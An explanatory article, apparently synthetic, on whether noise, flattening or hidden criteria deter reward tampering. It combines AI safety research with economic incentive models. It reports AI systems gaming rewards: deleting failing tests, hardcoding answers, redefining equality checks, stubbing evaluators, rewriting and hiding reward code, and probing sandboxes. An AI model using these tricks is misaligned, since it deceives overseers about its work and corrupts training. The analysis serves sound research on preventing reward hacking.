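# Does a looser link between outcomes and reward deter reward tampering?

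## Measured outcomes, reward and tampering

Reward tampering occurs when an agent interferes with the process that scores its work, raising the score without improving the work. The term comes from research on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, but the problem also arises wherever people are paid according to a number they can influence. One response is to make the reward depend less tightly on the number, for example by adding some luck, paying smaller bonuses or keeping the criteria secret. This may remove the incentive to tamper, or it may only mean that the prize must be bigger before tampering is worthwhile.

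A coding agent is a language model that can edit the files of a software project and run commands in it. Developers train such agents on real bugs. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, describes the usual procedure. The developers restore a public project to its state just before a bug was fixed, give the agent the bug report, and afterwards run tests that fail on the old code and pass once the bug is gone. If the tests pass, the agent gets its reward. The agent can earn that reward by repairing the fault, but Gui also lists known tricks, such as deleting the failing tests, writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers, or making the program quit early with a success status. The tests are often within easy reach because large projects keep them, together with the helper code that compares outputs, next to the source files that the agent has to edit, as *Online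 Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026) points out.

Several steps lie between what this agent does and what it gets:

action → true result → measured outcome → reward rule → reward received

The designer wants the true result, a program that works. Nobody can observe that directly, so the designer uses tests as a proxy. The tests record the measured outcome, which is a pass or a fail. The reward rule converts the measured outcome into a number, perhaps one point for a pass and nothing for a fail, and the training software stores that number as the reward. The *link strength*, written β, is the rise in expected reward when the measured outcome rises by one unit. For example, β is 1 if a pass earns one point and 0.5 if it earns half a point. Most scores in machine learning are proxies of this kind. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives user ratings as a proxy for helpful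 conversation and benchmark scores as a proxy for competence.

### Where an agent can interfere

A model can corrupt the measured outcome by deleting a test, or in subtler ways. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report by the AI evaluation organisation METR, documents several subtler cases involving OpenAI's o3 model. In one run, o3 redefined the equality operator in a software library so that the scoring code always found its answer equal to the correct one. In another, it replaced the evaluator with a stub that reported success for every program. Being able to read the scoring function seems to matter. o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one set of METR's tasks, and more than 43 times as often on a set where it could read the entire function, though METR adds that those tasks may also have been harder.

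An agent may also tamper with the reward rule itself. In the experiment reported in Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), researchers trained a language model on a series of milder cheats, such as flattering a user's politics and ticking off unfinished items on a checklist. They then gave it access to a version of its own code, including the part that set its reward. The model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials and hid the change in seven of them. A model without the training in milder cheats never tried to do so in 100,000 trials. The experiment shows that reward tampering can happen, but it is weak evidence of how often it happens elsewhere, because the set-up was artificial (the researchers told the model that it was in training and gave it a private scratchpad). Where the reward rule comes from human feedback, an agent can also influence the people who give it. In *Specification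 gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) imagine a traffic system that nudges its users towards destinations that are easier to reach.

The last target for tampering is the stored reward itself. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) lists the machine register that holds the reward signal among the things an agent might interfere with. For a real case, we have to look to animals. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes a 1954 experiment in which rats could stimulate their brains' pleasure centre through an electrode and kept pressing the button until they forgot to eat. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) made the general point before any of the language-model results: even an abstract reward, such as the score in a board game,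 has to exist physically somewhere, in a sensor or a set of transistors, and an agent with broad enough reach could tamper with it.

Whether β affects the reward from tampering depends on where the agent interferes. If the agent edits tests, the reward rule still calculates what it gains, so halving β halves that gain. But an agent that writes a high reward directly into memory bypasses the rule, so changing β has no effect on that reward.

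### Tampering, gaming and hacking

An agent can also collect undeserved reward without touching the reward process. This is specification gaming, which Krakovna and colleagues define as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of their examples, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block over instead. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells the best-known case, a boat-racing game. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle for ever and knock over three targets each time they reappeared, and it scored on average 20% more than human players without finishing the race. The game counted the score correctly, but the designers had tied the score to hitting targets rather than finishing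 the race.

In the coding case, deleting a test is tampering, and special-casing the test inputs is gaming, because the tests still run as written. Both are forms of *reward hacking*. Leike and colleagues make the same distinction because a more accurate reward fixes gaming, whereas preventing tampering requires better protection of the software, the hardware and the feedback.

The line between reward gaming and reward tampering is blurry in places. Amodei and colleagues describe a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess and so closes its eyes, which could count as either exploiting a badly worded task or disabling a sensor. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) presents a set of small test environments, including one where the agent can alter its own observations, and classifies this as reward gaming. Everitt and colleagues exclude gaming from their definition of tampering, but then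 concede that feeding false inputs to a reward function is a kind of gaming. Krakovna and colleagues treat all tampering as gaming.

Experimenters mostly do not separate tampering from other forms of reward hacking. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for coding agents, counts both hardcoded test answers and edited test files as reward hacking, though it has a separate detector for the edits. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists modifying the tests or the verifier (the automatic check that accepts or rejects an answer) alongside overfitting to visible tests. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) distinguishes interference with the tests from exploitation of a verifier's assumptions, but discusses both as reward hacking. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, use "specification gaming" for nearly the same range of behavior,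 and note that some authors reserve "reward hacking" for what happens during training. A published hacking rate can therefore fall without a fall in tampering.

Gui set recent coding models twenty hard tasks from three large open-source projects, with the network blocked and all later versions removed from the project's history. Nearly every model searched for the official fix, first in the history, then in the raw storage beneath it, then across the whole disk. This is gaming, because a copied fix would pass the tests without changing them. In some of the same runs, though, the models also probed the boundaries of the sandbox, which looks more like the groundwork for tampering.

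### How reward becomes behaviour

A trained agent chooses its actions using a *policy*, usually a neural network. In reinforcement learning, the policy attempts a task many times, the reward process scores the attempts, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to make the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely. The adjustment uses only the scores, so, as Gui puts it, training reinforces a hack just as it would a real solution. The adjustment also depends on differences in reward, so a model learns little from tasks it always solves or always fails, as Gui notes.

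There is fairly direct evidence that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes models more likely to exploit flaws in their tasks. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of openly available models, each with one model from before this training and one from after it. They measured how often the models exploited flaws in eight settings, for instance by passing a programming test whose expected answer was wrong. The rate rose in all four pairs, by 32% to 170%. Part of the rise may reflect greater competence, because some of the models from before the training struggled to get far enough in the more complicated settings to cheat.

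Two pictures of the resulting agent run through the literature, and they give different accounts of why a looser link might help.

In one, the agent is a planner, which predicts the reward that each course of action would bring and takes the best. Everitt and colleagues analyse this kind of agent. It has a reason to tamper whenever it can and tampering would raise its reward, even if it has never tampered before. The simplest planner is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about expected reward and not about the spread. A risk-averse planner prefers a certain reward to an uncertain one with the same expected value. Loosening the link changes the rewards the planner predicts, and its behaviour changes if a different course of action then becomes the best.

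In the other picture, reward strengthens the behaviours that led to it, and the agent makes no such calculation. *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay that popularised this view, argues that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent": reward for picking up rubbish strengthens the habits of noticing rubbish and putting it away, and the agent need not want reward. Such an agent tampers if tampering, or something like it, occurred during training and was highly rewarded. A looser link can help only by changing which attempts are highly rewarded, and by how much.

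Habits learned in training can carry over to other settings, though. Anthropic's researchers never trained their model in the setting where it could rewrite its reward. METR points out that o3 received no reward for its scores on METR's tasks, and takes its cheating there as a sign of what had been rewarded in training. Neither observation settles whether the models act from habit or plan for reward, since a planner that had learned to care about scores might do the same. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* allows for both, on the grounds that training favours any pattern of thought that leads to high-scoring behaviour, whether or not the pattern aims at reward. Researchers still dispute which explanation fits present models better, and the answer affects how far results about incentives apply to them.

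### Ways to loosen the link

Five kinds of measure come up again and again.

- *Noise* adds random variation to the reward that has nothing to do with what the agent did. Think of a fruit picker whose pay goes by weight, on a scale that wobbles by a kilo either way.
- *Flattening* lowers β, so that every difference in the measured outcome earns a smaller difference in reward. A shop cuts its sales commission from 10% to 2% and makes up the rest in salary.
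- *Random or hidden criteria* leave the agent unsure what will count, or how much. An examiner draws four questions from a syllabus of forty and tells nobody which. Another word for this is opacity.
- *Occasional checks* compare the measured outcome with the true result some of the time, usually with a penalty for a mismatch. Ticket inspectors board one tram in twenty.
- *Rerouted feedback* passes the evaluation through another judgement. A school sends its exam scripts to teachers in a distant town for marking. In one version, decoupled feedback, the agent receives feedback about an action other than the one it has just taken, so that the action taken cannot corrupt its own evaluation.

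Rerouting removes the agent's influence over the measurement. The distant teachers' marks can count for just as much as the local teachers' marks did, so β may not change, but the candidates can no longer pressure the marker. Noise, smaller bonuses and secret criteria leave the agent's influence in place but change how much the agent gains by using it.

Early forms of several of these ideas appear in Amodei and colleagues, who suggested capping the maximum reward, blinding the agent to how its reward arises, and combining several rewards. They noted that a cap deters rare strategies with enormous payoffs but doesn't stop the cleaning robot from closing its eyes and collecting the ordinary reward for a clean room. They also noted that several rewards together may be harder to hack than one, unless some bad behaviour raises them all at once.

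For a planner, tampering is advantageous when the extra expected reward outweighs the disadvantages, which include effort, any expected penalty and the reward the planner gives up by not doing the work. For a policy in training, tampering is advantageous when attempts with it score higher on average than attempts without it. A measure *deters* tampering if, with the measure in place, no gain the agent could obtain would make tampering advantageous. It merely *raises the stakes* if tampering is still advantageous once the gain is large enough or the disadvantages are small enough.

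Whether a measure deters tampering depends on how much the agent can gain. With a pass-or-fail reward, cheating on a task can gain at most one pass, so any disincentive larger than the value of a pass deters it completely. When a game score can climb without limit, some possible gain will always outweigh a fixed disincentive. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent has no reason to tamper with a reward function that already gives the maximum in every state. But such an agent has no reason to do the task either, so a useful measure has to discourage tampering more than it discourages the task.

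## What a looser link does to the gain from tampering

Consider a planner whose reward is a multiple of its measured outcome, plus some luck:

reward = β × measured outcome + noise

By tampering, the planner can add Δ to the measured outcome at a cost of c. The cost covers effort and any expected penalty, in the same units as the reward, and the noise averages zero whatever the planner does. Tampering then raises expected reward by βΔ, so a risk-neutral planner tampers when

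βΔ > c, or equivalently Δ > c/β

Suppose the planner loses 3 points by tampering. When β is 1, it tampers if it can add more than 3 units to the measured outcome. It needs to add more than 6 units when β is 0.5, and more than 30 when β is 0.1. A planner that can add at most 5 units stops tampering when β falls to 0.5, but one that can type in any number still tampers. If the planner loses no points by tampering, it tampers at every β above zero.

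Flattening on its own therefore raises how large Δ must be for tampering to be worthwhile. It deters tampering only if something else keeps Δ from exceeding c/β and c stays fixed as β falls, which it may not. Suppose the penalty for tampering is itself a deduction from the reward, of size βF. The condition for tampering becomes β(Δ − F) > c, where c now covers only disincentives outside the reward. Halving β then halves both the penalty and the gain. If a language model's only disincentives are deductions from its reward, c is zero and halving β leaves its preferences unchanged.

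### Noise and risk

The noise has dropped out of the condition. Add a coin toss worth plus or minus 100 points, and the planner faces the coin toss whether it tampers or not, so its expected gain is still βΔ − c. The usual objective in reinforcement learning is expected total reward, and a planner that pursued this objective faithfully would be risk-neutral and would ignore the noise altogether. (A learner that has to estimate averages from a limited number of noisy attempts is in a different position.)

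People mostly dislike risk, and one might expect a big enough gamble to put them off. The standard model of incentive pay predicts otherwise. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, describes a worker whose pay rises in a straight line with measured performance, where the measurement contains normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The worker has exponential utility, also known as constant absolute risk aversion, which means that a given gamble bothers them equally whether they are rich or poor. Leaving out any fixed salary, the uncertain pay is worth as much to this worker as a sure payment (the certainty equivalent) of

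β × expected measured outcome − cost − ½rβ²σ²

where r is the strength of the risk aversion. The last term is the price of the risk, and it contains nothing that the worker can change by working or cheating. A worker who tampers gains βΔ, pays c, and bears the same ½rβ²σ² as an honest colleague. The condition for tampering is βΔ > c again. Extra noise does make the job less attractive, so the employer has to pay more to fill it, and Holmström accordingly counts randomising a worker's pay as normally a waste of money.

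*The “Sales Agent” Problem* (Cadsby, Song and Zubanov, 2017) shows that additive noise leaves the choice of effort unchanged for any attitude to risk, not just under exponential utility, provided that the cost of effort is a sum of money. If one option is worth 2 points more than another before the coin lands, it is still worth 2 points more afterwards, heads or tails. If the cost is instead something like tedium, which isn't subtracted from the reward, noise can even strengthen the incentive, because an agent that may get a bad draw values an extra point more. Cadsby and colleagues cite an experiment by Sloof and van Praag (2010) in which people worked harder as the additive noise grew.

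Risk can deter tampering if it grows with the measured outcome, as it does when β is random. Suppose a coin toss sets β to 0 or 2, so that it still averages 1, and the agent has exponential utility with r = 1 and an honest measured outcome of 1. This agent values the honest reward as much as a certain 0.57. However far it inflates the measurement, it never values the reward at more than 0.69, because half the time it gets nothing. Tampering therefore gains the agent at most 0.13, and any cost above that deters it. With β fixed at 1, the gain would be Δ, which has no upper limit.

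This does deter tampering, but with two limitations. The agent still gains from tampering when it has no other downside, because β is never negative and a higher measurement never lowers the reward. Honest work also carries the same risk, so raising the measured outcome from 0 to 1 by honest means is now worth 0.57 to the agent instead of 1.

Cadsby and colleagues tested the two kinds of noise on 180 students at Zhejiang University. The students bought "certificates" at rising prices, and in every version of the game buying ten maximised expected earnings. In one version each certificate paid 10 units for sure, and a coin toss then added 31.6 units to the total or subtracted them. How risk-averse the students said they were was unrelated to how many certificates they bought. In another version each certificate paid 20 units or nothing on its own coin toss, and the more risk-averse students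 bought fewer. This relationship was stronger when a single toss determined whether all the certificates paid. The certificates stood for honest effort, so the experiment most directly shows that a random β discourages effort.

### A pass mark

Much reward comes as a pass or a fail, and there noise does change the gain from tampering. Suppose the agent earns 1 if its measured outcome plus normal noise reaches a threshold, and 0 otherwise. An honest agent sits 1 unit below the threshold. Write Φ(x) for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The honest agent passes with probability Φ(−1/σ), and an agent that has added Δ passes with probability Φ((Δ − 1)/σ). The gain from tampering is the difference between them:

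| Noise (σ) | Gain if Δ = 0.5 | Gain if Δ = 2 | Gain if Δ has no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.69 |

*Illustrative figures, before subtracting the cost of tampering.*

For an agent that can add 2 units, noise reduces the gain from tampering, roughly as its advocates would hope. With almost no noise, tampering turns a certain fail into a certain pass. At σ = 2, the honest agent passes 31% of the time by luck and the tamperer passes 69% of the time, so the gain in the probability of passing drops from about 1 to 0.38.

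An agent that can add only half a unit gains nothing from tampering when there is no noise, because it still falls short of the mark. Some noise creates an incentive to tamper, since the extra half unit then improves the odds of reaching the mark. The gain peaks at about 0.16, near σ = 0.74, and falls as noise increases further. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2017), in *Does improved information improve incentives?*, found a similar effect in a model of honest effort where pay begins only above a threshold. If the threshold is so high that the worker needs good luck to beat it, reducing the noise weakens the incentive to try.

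Noise also gives honest agents that would otherwise pass a reason to tamper. If the agent is 1 unit above the mark instead of below it, it passes without tampering when there is little noise. At σ = 2 it fails 31% of the time, so padding the measurement reduces its risk of failing.

An agent that can set the measurement at will can easily get around this by overshooting the mark. At σ = 2, it can add 7 units, which puts it three standard deviations above the mark and lets it pass 99.9% of the time. Its gain from tampering falls only because it is now more likely to pass honestly. For an agent that starts below the mark, the gain never falls below one half, however large σ becomes. If the downside of tampering is the same however much the agent changes the measurement, as it is for a coding agent that overwrites a test result, then a downside worth less than half a pass never deters an agent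 that starts below the mark.

This changes if bigger lies cost more. Without noise, the chance of passing jumps from 0 to 1 at the pass mark. Noise turns that jump into a gradual rise, and the slope of the rise is the link strength. For normal noise with standard deviation σ, the slope is at most about 0.4/σ. Adding noise before a threshold is therefore a kind of flattening, and if each unit of tampering costs at least 0.4/σ, no amount of it is worthwhile. If each unit costs 0.2, for example, σ = 2 is enough. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) uses this property in a model where people inflate their features, such as exam scores, to get a favourable decision. Each person manipulates only if the rise in the probability of acceptance exceeds the cost, and with enough noise nobody does.

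The drawback of a looser link is a less accurate test. In one of Braverman and Garg's examples, half the candidates are qualified, and an unqualified candidate can pass for a qualified one by giving up half of what acceptance is worth. Any fixed rule then gets half the decisions wrong, because unless the examiner rejects everybody, every unqualified candidate gets in, with or without cheating. If the measurement instead mistakes unqualified candidates for qualified ones half of the time, cheating raises their chance of acceptance by only 0.5. That isn't worth what they would give up, so nobody cheats, and the examiner gets 75% of decisions right. But the easier cheating is, the more noise is needed to deter it. If cheating meant giving up only a tenth of what acceptance is worth, the measurement would have to pass 90% of unqualified candidates by mistake, and accuracy would be 55%. If cheating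 meant giving up nothing, the noise needed to deter it would make the test useless.

Random criteria seem to help over a similar range. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) found that, on three datasets, choosing at random between two decision rules beat the best single rule when the cost of gaming was intermediate.

### Honest work as the alternative

So far the agent has chosen between tampering and leaving the measurement alone. Usually it can also raise the measurement by doing the job. Let honest work add h to the measured outcome and take effort worth k. The agent now compares three payoffs: 0 for idling, βh − k for honest work, and βΔ − c for tampering.

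Two invented examples show that the same cut in β can have very different effects. In the first, tampering adds more to the score than honest work does (1.5 against 1) but takes more effort (0.6 against 0.3). In the second, tampering adds less to the score (1.5 against 2) but takes less effort (0.5 against 0.9).

| β | Expensive tampering: honest / tamper | Choice | Cheap tampering: honest / tamper | Choice |
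|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 / 0.90 | tamper | 1.10 / 1.00 | honest |
| 0.5 | 0.20 / 0.15 | honest | 0.10 / 0.25 | tamper |
| 0.2 | −0.10 / −0.30 | idle | −0.50 / −0.20 | idle |

Where tampering is expensive, halving β makes the agent honest. Where tampering is cheap, the same cut turns an honest agent into a cheat. Honest work and tampering pay equally when βh − k = βΔ − c, which gives a switching point of

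β* = (c − k)/(Δ − h)

When tampering takes a lot of effort, β* is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The agent tampers above 0.6, works honestly between 0.3 and 0.6, and gives up below 0.3, where even honest work isn't worth the effort. When tampering takes little effort, β* is −0.4/−0.5 = 0.8, and the order of tampering and honest work is reversed. The agent works honestly above 0.8, tampers between 1/3 and 0.8, and gives up below 1/3.

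This is because a low β gives effort more weight relative to scores, which favours whichever option takes less effort. That option may be tampering. If tampering brings at least as high a score for less effort, the agent won't prefer honest work at any β, so the switching point is irrelevant.

The agent works honestly over some range of β only if honest work costs less per unit of measured outcome than tampering does, so that k/h is less than c/Δ. In the first example, k/h is 0.3 and c/Δ is 0.4, so there is such a range. If the cost of tampering falls from 0.6 to 0.4, c/Δ drops to 0.27 and the range disappears. Tampering still costs more in total than honest work, but as β falls the agent now switches directly from tampering to idling.

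Pass-or-fail tasks are a special case. If the agent is certain to succeed whether it fixes the bug or fakes the test result, both options bring one pass. Then h = Δ, β cancels out of the comparison, and the agent picks the easier option at any link strength that makes either worthwhile. If the bug is so hard that an honest attempt takes more effort than a fake and is less likely to pass, the agent tampers at every β high enough to make it act at all. Flattening the link therefore helps least on hard tasks, where the temptation to tamper is greatest.

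A designer who wants to use flattening would therefore need to know how much effort tampering takes and how much reward it yields, compared with honest work. Designers rarely have a list of the ways to tamper, let alone an estimate of the effort each one takes. In economic models of pay, effort and manipulation vary by degrees instead of being an either/or choice, which makes these jumps less abrupt.

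### Where the noise enters

In every noisy example so far, the tamperer faced the same noise as everyone else, or at least had to work against it. That holds only if the noise enters after the agent interferes. Braverman and Garg assume this in their model, where a candidate can raise their expected score by cramming for the exam but can't control how well they sleep the night before.

Suppose instead that luck affects the true result, and that the agent tampers at a later stage, by replacing the measured outcome with its own figure. Honest work then carries a risk that tampering avoids. In the earlier example with β = 0.5, honest work was worth 0.20 and tampering 0.15. If the agent has exponential utility with r = 1, and luck in the true result has a standard deviation of 1, the risk lowers the value of honest work by ½rβ²σ² = 0.125, to 0.075. Tampering is still worth 0.15, so the added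 noise leads a previously honest agent to tamper.

When reward depends on a pass mark, noise can make tampering more attractive even to a risk-neutral agent. If a software test sometimes fails good code at random, an agent that repairs the code carefully may earn nothing, while one that overwrites the test result avoids that risk. A designer who wants noise to deter tampering has to add it after the last point the agent can alter.

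It also matters whether the noise is in the measurement or in the decision that follows. An examiner could measure precisely and then promise to decide partly by lottery. Braverman and Garg show that this promise is unstable, because once candidates believe it and stop manipulating, the examiner has accurate scores and would decide better by ignoring the lottery. If the measurement itself is noisy, the examiner doesn't need to promise anything, since they never have accurate scores.

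An agent that can write the reward signal directly bypasses the noise and the pass mark as well as β. Flattening then makes tampering more attractive relative to honest work, because it lowers the reward for honest work and leaves the forged reward unchanged. Suppose writing to memory brings a reward of 1 and takes effort equivalent to 0.5, for a net payoff of 0.5. The only other option is honest work, which adds 1 to the outcome and takes effort equivalent to 0.3. At β = 1, honest work has a net payoff of 0.7, so the agent does it. At β = 0.5, that payoff falls to 0.2, so the agent forges the reward instead.

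### The limiting case

Downsides outside the reward have been the main deterrent in these examples. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) studied the case without such downsides. They asked whether a designer can find a proxy reward that is safe to optimise, meaning that no increase in expected proxy reward could ever come with a decrease in expected true reward.

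Their definition compares pairs of policies by value, which is expected total reward with later rewards counting for less. A proxy and a true reward function are *hackable* if there are two policies, A and B, where A has a higher value than B under the proxy but a lower value under the true reward. If no such pair exists, they are *unhackable*. The definition covers tampering if the description of the environment includes the effects of tampering, for instance by recording whether a sensor is intact.

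Changing β from one positive value to another cannot make a hackable pair unhackable, because multiplying the proxy by a positive number multiplies every policy's value by that number and leaves the ranking unchanged. Zero-mean noise also leaves the ranking unchanged, because a policy's value is an expectation. At β = 0, every policy has the same proxy value, so the pair is unhackable, but the proxy is useless for training.

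A proxy can sometimes leave out part of what matters without ever ranking a worse outcome above a better one. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 for each room cleaned. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, since it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot doesn't choose at random which rooms to clean.

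That proxy stops being safe once the robot can act at random. A policy that cleans the bedroom with probability one half and does nothing else has a value of 0.5 under both rewards. A policy that cleans only the kitchen has a proxy value of 0 and a true value of 1. The first policy therefore scores higher than the second under the proxy but lower under the true reward.

The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalises this. Over the set of all stochastic policies, meaning those that may choose actions at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant, giving every policy the same value. (The paper's abstract mentions only the constant case.) In practice, then, an unhackable proxy either ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or doesn't distinguish between policies at all.

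The proof is geometric. Each policy can be described by its visit counts, which are how often it is expected to take each action in each state, with later visits discounted. A policy's value is the sum of its visit counts weighted by the rewards. Because this sum is linear, policies with the same value lie on a flat surface, like a contour line on an evenly sloping hillside. Each of the two rewards has such a surface through any given policy. If the two surfaces differ, they cross, and in one of the wedges between them, value is higher than the given policy's under the first reward and lower under the second. The set of all stochastic policies is continuous, so some policy always lies in that wedge, and the pair is hackable. To be unhackable, the two rewards must share the same surfaces and rise in the same direction, which means that they agree on every comparison between policies.

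The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, that every state can be reached, and that reward depends only on the current state and action. It makes no other assumption about how the environment responds to actions. It applies to any set of policies that contains a small continuous region of policy space. Skalse and colleagues therefore conclude that it doesn't help to consider only policies whose value is close to the best possible, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, because both sets contain such a region.

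The result is more favourable for a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic policies in a finite environment. Skalse and colleagues prove that such a set has a non-constant proxy that is unhackable and yet ranks the policies differently from the true reward. Their proof gradually changes the true reward towards its opposite and stops as soon as two policies that differed in value become equal, before any comparison has flipped. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that the original statement lacked, which is that the visit counts of the policies must not all lie on one line. The condition is needed because, with only two policies, a non-constant reward must prefer one or the other, so two such rewards either agree completely or contradict each other.

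Merging policies in this way is a natural reading of "loosening the link", because the reward stops distinguishing between outcomes that differ only a little. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy a simplification if it only turns some of the true reward's preferences into ties. Over all stochastic policies, only a constant reward can do that. Over finite lists of policies, other simplifications are sometimes possible, but the options are limited. In a small environment with two states, two actions and four deterministic policies, every ranking that a reward function could produce allowed exactly one pair of policies to be tied, and the pair depended on the ranking. Tying three policies always made the whole reward constant. A designer who rounds off the scores therefore can't be sure of merging the right pair.

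Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. A single pair of policies in the wrong order makes a proxy hackable, even if the difference in true value is tiny or neither policy would ever arise in training. The definition also counts harmless cases in which a policy with high true value does badly on the proxy. For example, a dishwashing robot could in principle solve climate change, but nobody would fault the dishwashing reward for failing to encourage that. The theorem rules out a guarantee against hacking but doesn't predict how often hacking will occur. Skalse and colleagues conclude that a guarantee has to come from restricting which policies the agent can adopt, limiting how hard training searches among them, or dropping reward optimisation altogether.

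## Weaker incentives in economic models of manipulation

A designer who cannot rule out manipulation still has to choose how strongly to link reward to outcomes. Economists have studied this choice for teachers, borrowers and company executives, and many of them assume that an agent can exaggerate a little or a lot, with larger exaggerations costing more. Suppose that adding Δ to the measured outcome costs the agent Δ²/(2m), where a higher m means a more manipulable measurement. If the strength of the link is β, the agent gains βΔ in reward, so its best choice is Δ = mβ. Halving β halves the exaggeration, but no β above zero ends it, because a small enough exaggeration always gains the agent more than it costs. If manipulation instead has a fixed cost c, the agent manipulates only if it can add more than c/β to the measured outcome.

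### Work that nobody measures

Strong incentives can do harm even when nobody cheats. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start from a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics expected them to neglect whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing. (Some teachers cheated as well. In 1989, one in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her geography students answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.)

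Suppose a teacher divides her effort between basic skills, which the tests measure, and thinking skills, which they don't. If the teacher is risk-neutral, the best link strength is

β = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂)

B₁ is the value to the school of a little more work on basic skills, and B₂ is the value of a little more work on thinking skills. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂, which comes from the teacher's cost of effort, is the amount of work on thinking skills that she drops for each extra unit of work on basic skills. If both kinds of work are worth 1 per unit and the ratio is 0.6, the best β is 0.4. If work on thinking skills is worth 2 per unit instead, the best β is −0.2, so the school would ideally pay teachers for lower scores. Since teachers could easily produce low scores on purpose, the practical answer is a fixed salary.

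Holmström and Milgrom also give an example where a fixed payment is best from the outset. A homeowner can check whether a builder finishes on time but can't measure care. The builder doesn't mind how to divide work between speed and care, so any bonus for speed draws all the builder's attention to speed. If a careless job is worthless, the homeowner should offer no bonus, even to a risk-neutral builder. This depends on the builder's indifference and on their willingness to do some work without a bonus, since an agent that worked only for reward would do nothing for a fixed payment.

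George Baker's *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992) reached a related conclusion for a single task whose measurement is more misleading at some times than at others. For example, a salesperson might have good days and bad days. On a good day, each unit of effort adds 1 to recorded sales and 1 to profit. On a bad day, each unit adds 2 to recorded sales and nothing to profit, because the customers later return the goods. The salesperson knows which kind of day it is, but the firm doesn't. If effort e costs e²/2 and the two kinds of day are equally common, the best commission is 0.2 per recorded sale, compared with 1 if every day were good.

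The lower commission limits the damage by making the salesperson do less of everything, including the work the firm wants. The salesperson still works twice as hard on bad days (0.4 units of effort) as on good ones (0.2 units), the same ratio as at any other commission. The arrangement yields only a fifth of the surplus that it would if the firm could tell the days apart.

Deliberate manipulation can be modeled in the same way as risk. With the quadratic cost above, the agent spends ½mβ² on exaggeration, which has the same form as the risk premium, ½rβ²σ². Holmström and Milgrom point out that manipulation and risk can lead to exactly the same optimal incentives. If honest effort costs e²/2 and is worth 1 per unit, the best β is 1/(1 + m). When m is 1, the designer sets β to ½ instead of 1, and the agent exaggerates half as much and works half as hard.

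### Committing to underuse the data

Sometimes the designer wants an accurate judgement instead of more work. A search engine, for example, wants to rank websites by relevance, and website owners adjust their pages to rank higher. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study this problem with a model in which agents differ in two ways. Each has a true characteristic, η (here, the site's relevance), and an ability to manipulate, γ (here, the owner's skill at search optimisation). The search engine observes

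x = η + mβγ

and gives the site a score of βx plus a constant. It wants this score to be as close as possible to η, and it measures failure by the average squared error.

Manipulation makes the search engine less accurate because γ varies between owners, so a high x may mean a relevant site or a skilled manipulator. A larger β makes skilled manipulation a more likely explanation. If every owner exaggerated by the same amount, the search engine could subtract that amount without losing accuracy.

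Suppose m is 1, η and γ each have a variance of 1, and the two are unrelated. The search engine first collects data while scores don't depend on x, so nobody manipulates and the best β appears to be 1. When it adopts that rule, the owners start to manipulate, and the best β for the new data is 0.5. Adopting 0.5 reduces manipulation, and the next estimates are 0.8, 0.61 and 0.73. They settle at about 0.68, the *fixed point*, which is the best rule for the data that the rule itself produces.

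A lower β is better still. If the search engine takes the owners' response into account, its average squared error is

(1 − β)² + β⁴

The first term is the error from giving too little weight to real differences in relevance, and the second is the error from manipulation. The total is lowest when β is about 0.59. At the fixed point of 0.68, the search engine is already making the best use of the data it has, so lowering β slightly adds very little error from using that data less well, while making the data noticeably cleaner.

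| Rule | β | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the data | 0 | 1.00 |
| Assume nobody manipulates | 1 | 1.00 |
| Fixed point | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Best rule with commitment | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Promise 0.59, then switch | 0.74 | 0.26 |

*The values of β are Frankel and Kartik's; the errors follow from the formula and from the data that each rule produces.*

Compared with the fixed point, the best committed rule cuts each owner's manipulation by only 14% and the error by 9%. Ending manipulation would require a β of zero, which means ignoring the data. Commitment can help much more when skilled manipulators tend to have low-quality sites. But when manipulation skill and site quality are unrelated, Frankel and Kartik show that the best β never falls below about 79% of its fixed-point value, no matter how manipulable the data are.

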